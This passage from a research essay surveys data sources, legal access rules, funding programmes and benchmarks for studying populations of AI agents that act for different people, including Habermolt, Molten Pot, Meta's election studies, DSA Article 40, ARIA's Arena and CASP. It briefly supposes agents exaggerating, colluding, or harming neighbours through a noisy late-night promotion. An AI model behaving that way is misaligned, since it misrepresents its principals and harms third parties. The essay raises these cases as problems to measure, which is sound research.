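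Such tables can show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether users got what they wanted or whether it left anyone else worse off. A minimum group size of 100 would also hide the forty residents who prefer late closing. The rule matters less in a service with millions of users, but groups can still fall below 100 when researchers divide users by region, occupation and opinion at once.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are open collections of about a million individual conversations each. According to the PRISM paper, these conversations came from narrow communities and include many coding and other practical tasks. The collections also lack detailed surveys of the users. Most importantly, they record one person talking to a model, not an agent acting for that person among others.

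### Habermolt

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, comes closer to what a societal model needs. Low, Duys and colleagues describe it in *HABERMOLT* (2026). Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent joins open discussions where it judges that it has enough information to represent the user, and writes an opinion.

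Agents can also propose a joint statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats every other one wins, and a further rule settles cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Users can later correct anything their agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

By May 2026 Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues compared opinions within each deliberation using a standard measure of text similarity, on which 1 means identical in content. Similarity averaged 0.745 among opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 among those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. The agents' opinions may have reflected the language model's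 usual output more than their users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive opinions.

The researchers also tried other ways of producing a joint statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each agent would prefer the result to a baseline summary written in one step, and rated how specific the result's proposed policy was.

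| Method | Preferred to the baseline: GPT judge | Preferred to the baseline: Claude judge | Specificity (1–5): GPT judge | Specificity (1–5): Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One-step summary with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't become more specific without losing some support. The GPT judge's scores fit this conclusion well, but the specific statement lost very little support in the Claude judge's scores, and neither judge can replace asking the users.

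Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own system ever revised an opinion. The records don't show whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked. Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that people don't bother to correct an agent when the outcome will change nothing. They also warn that someone could enter several agents or have one exaggerate, which is the strategic reporting the town would face.

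Habermolt has real people, separate agents and a working institution, and its code is open, but it doesn't measure how satisfied people are with the outcome. Its designers could measure this by asking a random sample of users to rank the final statements themselves, then comparing the winner with the one the agents chose. Users would have a reason to take part carefully if a housing association or club agreed to act on the result.

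### Agents dealing with one another

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, agents that belong to different people talk to each other in public. But Low and Duys note that nothing links an agent's posts to its owner's opinions, so researchers cannot tell from the posts whether the agents serve their owners.

Even good records would be hard to learn from. Suppose bar owners' agents always ask the town to let bars stay open one extra hour, and the residents' agents accept 80% of the time. Nobody could tell from the log how residents would respond to a request for four extra hours. An agent trained on the log might wrongly assume they would accept, and if all the owners' agents started asking for four hours, the residents' agents might stop accepting even one.

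*Molten Pot* tests how well agents can learn from logs alone in mixed-motive games. It provides about one terabyte of recorded play from five Melting Pot worlds and 47 scenarios. The easiest test keeps the other players the same. Another mixes the records of many kinds of partner, and the hardest puts agents in social situations absent from the training records. Four standard algorithms had clear difficulty learning robust strategies. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announces a talk by Claude Formanek on the work, algorithms with high scores often failed when roles or partners' willingness to reciprocate changed.

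This is the best open source of the three for studying how to learn from agents' records, but all the players and their preferences are artificial. Its results are another reason to want records from before and after a rule change, ideally one that took effect at different times in different places.

### What the Meta election studies teach

For the 2020 American election, Meta worked with academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study the company's records from the inside, and the first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. In one experiment, the team gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because only Meta could change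 the feeds.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for other projects. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he argued that the academics depended on Meta because its staff handled the raw data and knew what the company recorded, while the academics could hardly ask for measurements they didn't know existed.

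According to their papers, the researchers registered their analyses in advance, took no pay from Meta, and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. These safeguards are a good answer to the suspicion that Meta suppressed unwelcome results, but a weaker answer to Wagner, whose complaint also covers the choice of questions.

Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking algorithm around the election, while the feed experiment was running, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was itself unusual. Studies of AI agents would be even more prone to this problem because companies often replace the underlying model. The records would have to include the model version, its instructions and the date of every change.

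### What European law allows

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a large platform's internal data, so access does not depend on the company's goodwill. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses their funding, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. If it approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

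The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, or the measures platforms take against these risks. A study of whether agents manipulate voters should qualify, but a general study of how well agents balance their users' interests might not, unless the researchers could link it to one of these risks.

Article 40 also applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It does not cover AI services as such. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but there is no right of access without designation. Designation as a search engine might also leave some other uses of ChatGPT outside the rules. Researchers can more easily get data on an assistant built into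 a designated social network, at least where the assistant affects the network's risks. They would probably still be unable to get data on agents that companies run privately through a paid connection to a model.

### Workable terms

Researchers will therefore need a voluntary agreement to get most records of AI agents. Suppose a company runs the agents that negotiate closing times for many towns. It could keep the records in a secure room, a locked-down computer system where approved researchers run their analyses and can take out only checked results. The University of Michigan already holds data from the Meta studies for approved researchers. To meet Wagner's objection, the company should also publish a full list of what it records and a small artificial dataset, so that outsiders can propose questions and test their code.

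The records would be much more useful if the researchers could survey consenting residents and link their answers to what each resident's agent did. The researchers could freely explore the data from a random fifth of the towns, then register their questions and methods before looking at the rest. This would let them look for unexpected patterns without choosing the final analysis by its result.

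The researchers should have the right to publish whatever they find. The company could have 30 days to point out personal data or trade secrets, and an independent referee could settle disputes. An agreement should also prevent the company from ending access when early results are unfavourable.

Privacy sets a harder limit. One common protection adds random noise to each published count, so nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In the standard version, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people. That hardly matters for a group of 4,000, but it is more than a third of the forty residents who want late closing. Researchers could combine similar towns to get larger groups, though they might then miss what is peculiar to one town. To report on a single small minority, they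 would need its members to give informed consent to more detailed publication, knowing that neighbours might recognise them.

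## Funding programmes and the record of shared testbeds in other sciences

Even with good access to records, someone has to pay to build a societal model and keep it running. In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Google DeepMind, the British research funder ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The fund is for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents deployed by different people and organisations.

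### The 2026 call

In their call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners put testbeds first among four areas of research. The others are the behaviour of agent networks, the infrastructure that agents use to identify and trust each other, and oversight. The funders describe the lack of realistic, reproducible environments as "the first major bottleneck", because without such environments researchers can hardly compare results in the other areas. They credit stylised games and simulated social environments with important progress, but say these "face important limitations".

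The funders do not list the limitations, but they describe what they want instead: populations of frontier models that interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and ways to communicate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) gives as examples virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations.

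According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, researchers could apply for a Tier 1 grant of up to $300,000 for pilot studies and focused investigations, or a Tier 2 grant of $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Grants in both tiers last one or two years. The whole fund could cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000, spread over all four areas. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to notify applicants in autumn. As of September 2026, the Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog.

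The call sets five criteria for a testbed:

- **Scalable:** it can hold a realistic number of agents with suitably varied tools and knowledge.
- **High-fidelity:** it captures how frontier agents behave, not a coarse abstraction of them.
- **Externally valid:** its builders can explain when conclusions from it should be trusted in deployment and when they should not.
- **Safe and secure:** researchers can study dangerous collective behaviour without releasing it.
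- **Reproducible:** other researchers can use it to compare methods.

### Where the criteria conflict

The funders acknowledge a trade-off between scale and fidelity. At the June 2025 prices used earlier, one run with 10,000 agents and long personal descriptions cost about $208,000 with GPT-4.1. A $1 million grant would pay for four such runs and leave about $168,000 for everything else. The funders suggest replacing frontier agents with smaller models trained to imitate them. Researchers would have to test these models in groups as well as alone, because small errors in individual behaviour can grow when agents react to each other.

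Fidelity also conflicts with reproducibility. Companies often replace their best models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its maker has withdrawn. A model that researchers can download and keep solves this problem but soon falls behind, as Gemma 2 did after the Concordia contest. Saving every message would let others check the analysis but not rerun the experiment.

Making a testbed safe can reduce its external validity. A secure testbed keeps agents away from real money, the open internet and people who have not agreed to take part, but these may drive the behaviour researchers want to study. In a simulated version of the town with the disputed bars, owners cannot go bankrupt, so they have no strong reason to look for a loophole in the closing rule. A study of real owners would include that pressure, but other researchers could not rerun the same year in the same town.

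### What the call excludes

The funders will not pay for "toy systems", which include repeated games with payoff tables unless the applicants have a credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory. A study like CoopEval could therefore qualify only with such a method.

Two other exclusions matter more for societal models. The call excludes projects whose main purpose is to help people cooperate, such as AI mediation or AI for democratic institutions, and research on inequality between people with more capable agents and people with less capable ones. The funders say the excluded topics belong to other programmes, concern single agents or fall outside the call's technical focus.

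Suppose the town's residents send agents to negotiate a closing time. A study of whether those agents collude would fit the call, but a study of whether the negotiation serves the residents might count as AI for human cooperation. If the sixty who prefer early closing can afford better agents than the other forty, a study of how this affects the outcome would probably count as research on inequality between agents. The call may therefore produce realistic testbeds with many principals but no measure of how well the outcome serves each principal's preferences. Builders could add that measure with little extra work if they recorded what each principal wanted before the agents started.

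The call could also help test whether a lack of reward explains the scarcity of realistic models, because it offers money for realism and excludes most small games. The funders could publish how many testbed proposals they received and why they rejected some. A shortage of credible proposals would suggest that missing data or the difficulty of validation is a bigger obstacle than a lack of reward.

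### Earlier grants by the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation has a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, and one of its stated aims is to fund new benchmark environments and measures of cooperation. The foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024 and five more in July 2025.

The table groups these 17 grants by the most realistic setting in which the grantees planned to produce or test their results. The grouping relies only on the published descriptions. The settings range from theory, the least realistic, to deployed systems. The amounts are approximate because some grants were converted from other currencies, at $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and 10.5 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

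| Setting | Grants | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | $0.6m | A laboratory for game theory; a definition of intention |
| Stylised game | 2 | $0.2m | Public goods games with many players |
| Simulation | 6 | $1.3m | The 2023 Melting Pot contest; norms for sharing a common resource |
| People | 4 | $1.4m | Human judgements of who helped or hindered whom; support for humanitarian negotiators |
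| Deployed systems | 0 | – | – |
| No such setting described | 3 | $0.2m | A study of risks to international security |

Stylised games received about 5% of the money, so this foundation's choices do little to explain why such games are popular. Several projects could be classified differently. One on learning in "more complex games" could belong under simulation instead of stylised games, and one on measuring cooperation "may involve" people. But none of the descriptions mentions testing agents that are already in public use. The lists omit unsuccessful proposals and four other grants from 2025 that the foundation had not yet published.

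The project closest to a societal model is Policy Aggregation, for which Ariel Procaccia at Harvard University received a grant of $233,264. It uses people's observed behaviour to infer their preferences, then combines these into rules for one AI system. The two methods for combining them are voting and Nash welfare, which multiplies everybody's utilities instead of adding them.

Nash welfare avoids one of the town's problems, because multiplying the second group's scale by 1.2 multiplies the score of both closing times by 1.2⁴⁰ and so cannot change the winner. But the result depends on where each scale starts. Originally, late closing scores zero because sixty people value it at 0. If those sixty valued early closing at 6 and late closing at 3, the gap would still be 3 points, but late closing would win, because 3⁶⁰ × 5⁴⁰ is larger than 6⁶⁰ × 1⁴⁰. A modeller would therefore have to justify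 what counts as zero. The project also has a single AI system, so researchers cannot use it to study what happens when people's own agents bargain or exaggerate.

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that it is too early to judge the long-term effect of many of its grants.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA has a much larger programme of its own, *Scaling Trust*, which aims to let AI agents deal with each other securely. Its centrepiece will be the Arena, a physical site in Britain where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others, called red teams, will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses.

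In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, ARIA set aside an initial £10 million of the programme's £49.8 million for the Arena and planned to launch it in October, but the launch is now due in early 2027. In each challenge, an agent gets a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on leaking certain data. ARIA proposed to plot task performance and security on the same graph, because an agent that never interacts with anyone is perfectly secure but useless.

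The Arena will have several features of a societal model, including agents with different principals, a working market and real customers, whose purchases the designers cannot script. But the proposed scores do not measure effects on people outside a deal. Agents for two bars could score well by agreeing on a late-night promotion, completing their tasks and leaking no information, even if the noise kept the neighbours awake. ARIA expected to refine the scoring with participants, so it could still add a measure of such harm.

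The other projects are mainly about security. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven that build tools, including tools for checking cryptographic protocols and embedding watermarks in robots' movements. Two theory teams work on cryptography and computational complexity. In its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), ARIA had planned for three research centres and 4 to 12 other teams in the theory track, and it still awards grants every quarter. In a revised version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, "AI Game Theory" is no longer a core pillar of the research agenda.

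This emphasis suits a programme about trust. A secure agent does what its own principal has authorised, and ARIA can test that without weighing one principal's interests against another's.

### Shared tests with an outside fact

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, provides the best record of what a shared test can do for a science. It has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have found a protein's shape by experiment, or are about to, hold back the result. The organisers publish only the protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental shape.

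One of the main scores averages the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100 for one protein, the score is 70.

For many years, teams made slow progress on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's program AlphaFold came first at CASP in 2018, and its successor reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. CASP's organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

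CASP was only one cause of this success. DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimental biologists had been filling since 1971, and it had more computing power than most academic teams. Nobody can know how the field would have developed without the contest. CASP's clearest contribution was to make a newcomer's result credible, because DeepMind could not have seen the answers.

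In his 2017 essay on fifty years of data science, the statistician David Donoho described a more general pattern, the "common task", and credited the idea to the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors share public training data and try to predict the same thing, and a referee scores their methods on data they have not seen. DARPA's speech recognition contests worked this way. Donoho considers the common task a main reason for machine learning's success, and observes that the successes came in fields that used it systematically. Part of that success may instead come from the problems themselves, since common tasks are easiest to set up for problems with clear answers, which may also be easier for machines to learn.

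One of Donoho's examples used real people's preferences. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million for a method that predicted other ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, and a team won the prize in 2009. Netflix never put the complete winning method into service, partly because the gain did not justify the engineering work. It also cancelled a second contest because of privacy concerns, after researchers showed they could identify some customers from their ratings. The contest was a good test of how well a method predicted people's film ratings, but it did not measure whether better predictions made them more satisfied with the service.

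Melting Pot and Concordia also kept their final scenarios hidden, but they scored agents by rewards the designers had defined. CASP and Netflix scored predictions against facts neither the organisers nor the competitors could choose. CASP also had a steady supply of new proteins, so teams could not succeed by adapting to an old test.

### What could play that part for a society

What people report or do after a rule changes is a better candidate for the outside fact than a welfare total, which cannot serve because it depends on the choice of welfare function.

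Suppose 20 towns have decided to close their bars earlier next year. Organisers survey the residents and release the answers. Teams then submit sealed predictions of how the share of satisfied residents will change in each group, and a second survey a year later measures the actual changes. The table gives invented results, in percentage points, for a town where 60 residents wanted early closing and 40 did not.

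| | The sixty | The forty | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +30 | −40 | +2 |
| Model A's prediction | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Model B's prediction | +25 | −30 | +3 |

Model A predicts the total exactly but entirely misses the conflict between the two groups. Model B is off by one point on the total and by only 5 and 10 points on the groups. Scoring the contest on totals would favour the wrong model, so organisers would have to score each group separately. They could do this without deciding how much one group's loss should count against the other's gain. The town would still have to decide which outcome it prefers.

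Towns are harder to predict than proteins in some respects. Residents might react to a forecast, so the predictions should stay sealed. A new bus route in the same year could also make people happier, and surveys in similar towns that kept their old closing time would help separate its effect from that of the new closing time. Organisers should also enter a very simple prediction, such as no change at all. If a detailed model cannot beat it, the test has not shown that the detail helps.

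Field experiments already under way could provide real-world results to check models against sooner. According to *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (Marine Technology News, 2026), 19 research projects will study how AI affects workers, including loan officers at East African banks and American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis. Modellers could register predictions before the results appear. Most of the projects seem to focus on wages, productivity and careers, so they would test how people respond to AI but not how well an institution reconciles their preferences.

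Short grants are a further difficulty. A two-year project could include one follow-up survey after a year, but only if the first survey began almost at once. Schmidt Sciences normally pays for large projects through one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones. This lets it stop supporting a project that fails, but a contest like CASP becomes more useful the longer it runs.

### The risk of another narrow benchmark

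A well-funded testbed could narrow the range of research in the field. ARIA tentatively planned to offer £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season, which would give teams a strong reason to specialise in whatever the Arena scores. The winners of the Melting Pot contest specialised in this way when they wrote separate rules for each simulated world.

ARIA proposed several remedies in its request for partners. It can add or retire challenges every quarter, and it wants outsiders to be able to propose new ones. It plans to score agents on their performance across different challenges as a secondary measure. It also intends to publish the results, including transcripts, so that others can look for agents that score well for the wrong reasons. CASP's organisers also revised their challenges after AlphaFold's success, dropping some categories in 2022 and adding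 harder ones, such as the structures of RNA molecules.

However, new challenges make progress harder to measure. If the best agent completes 60% of its tasks in one quarter and 70% in the next, the agents may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. ARIA plans to enter its own baseline agent, which could help distinguish the two. If the score of an unchanged baseline also rose by 10 points, the tasks would probably have become easier. This comparison only works if ARIA can keep using the same underlying model, which is a reason to build the baseline on a model it can store.

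Another remedy is to support several testbeds and make it easy to move between them. The joint call invites proposals for software that connects different testbeds or records what agents do in any of them. A finding that holds in both a marketplace and a simulated town built by separate teams is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them, although both could share the same weaknesses if they use the same language model. Each testbed also needs users, and researchers have little reason to switch to a new one before others do. The funders encourage testbed builders to work with grantees in the other areas, which could give a new testbed its first users.

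Testbed builders could also include a few stylised games with known equilibria. Running a Prisoner's Dilemma through the same software would reveal basic faults, such as the lack of a dilemma in Downes and colleagues' shared-store experiment.
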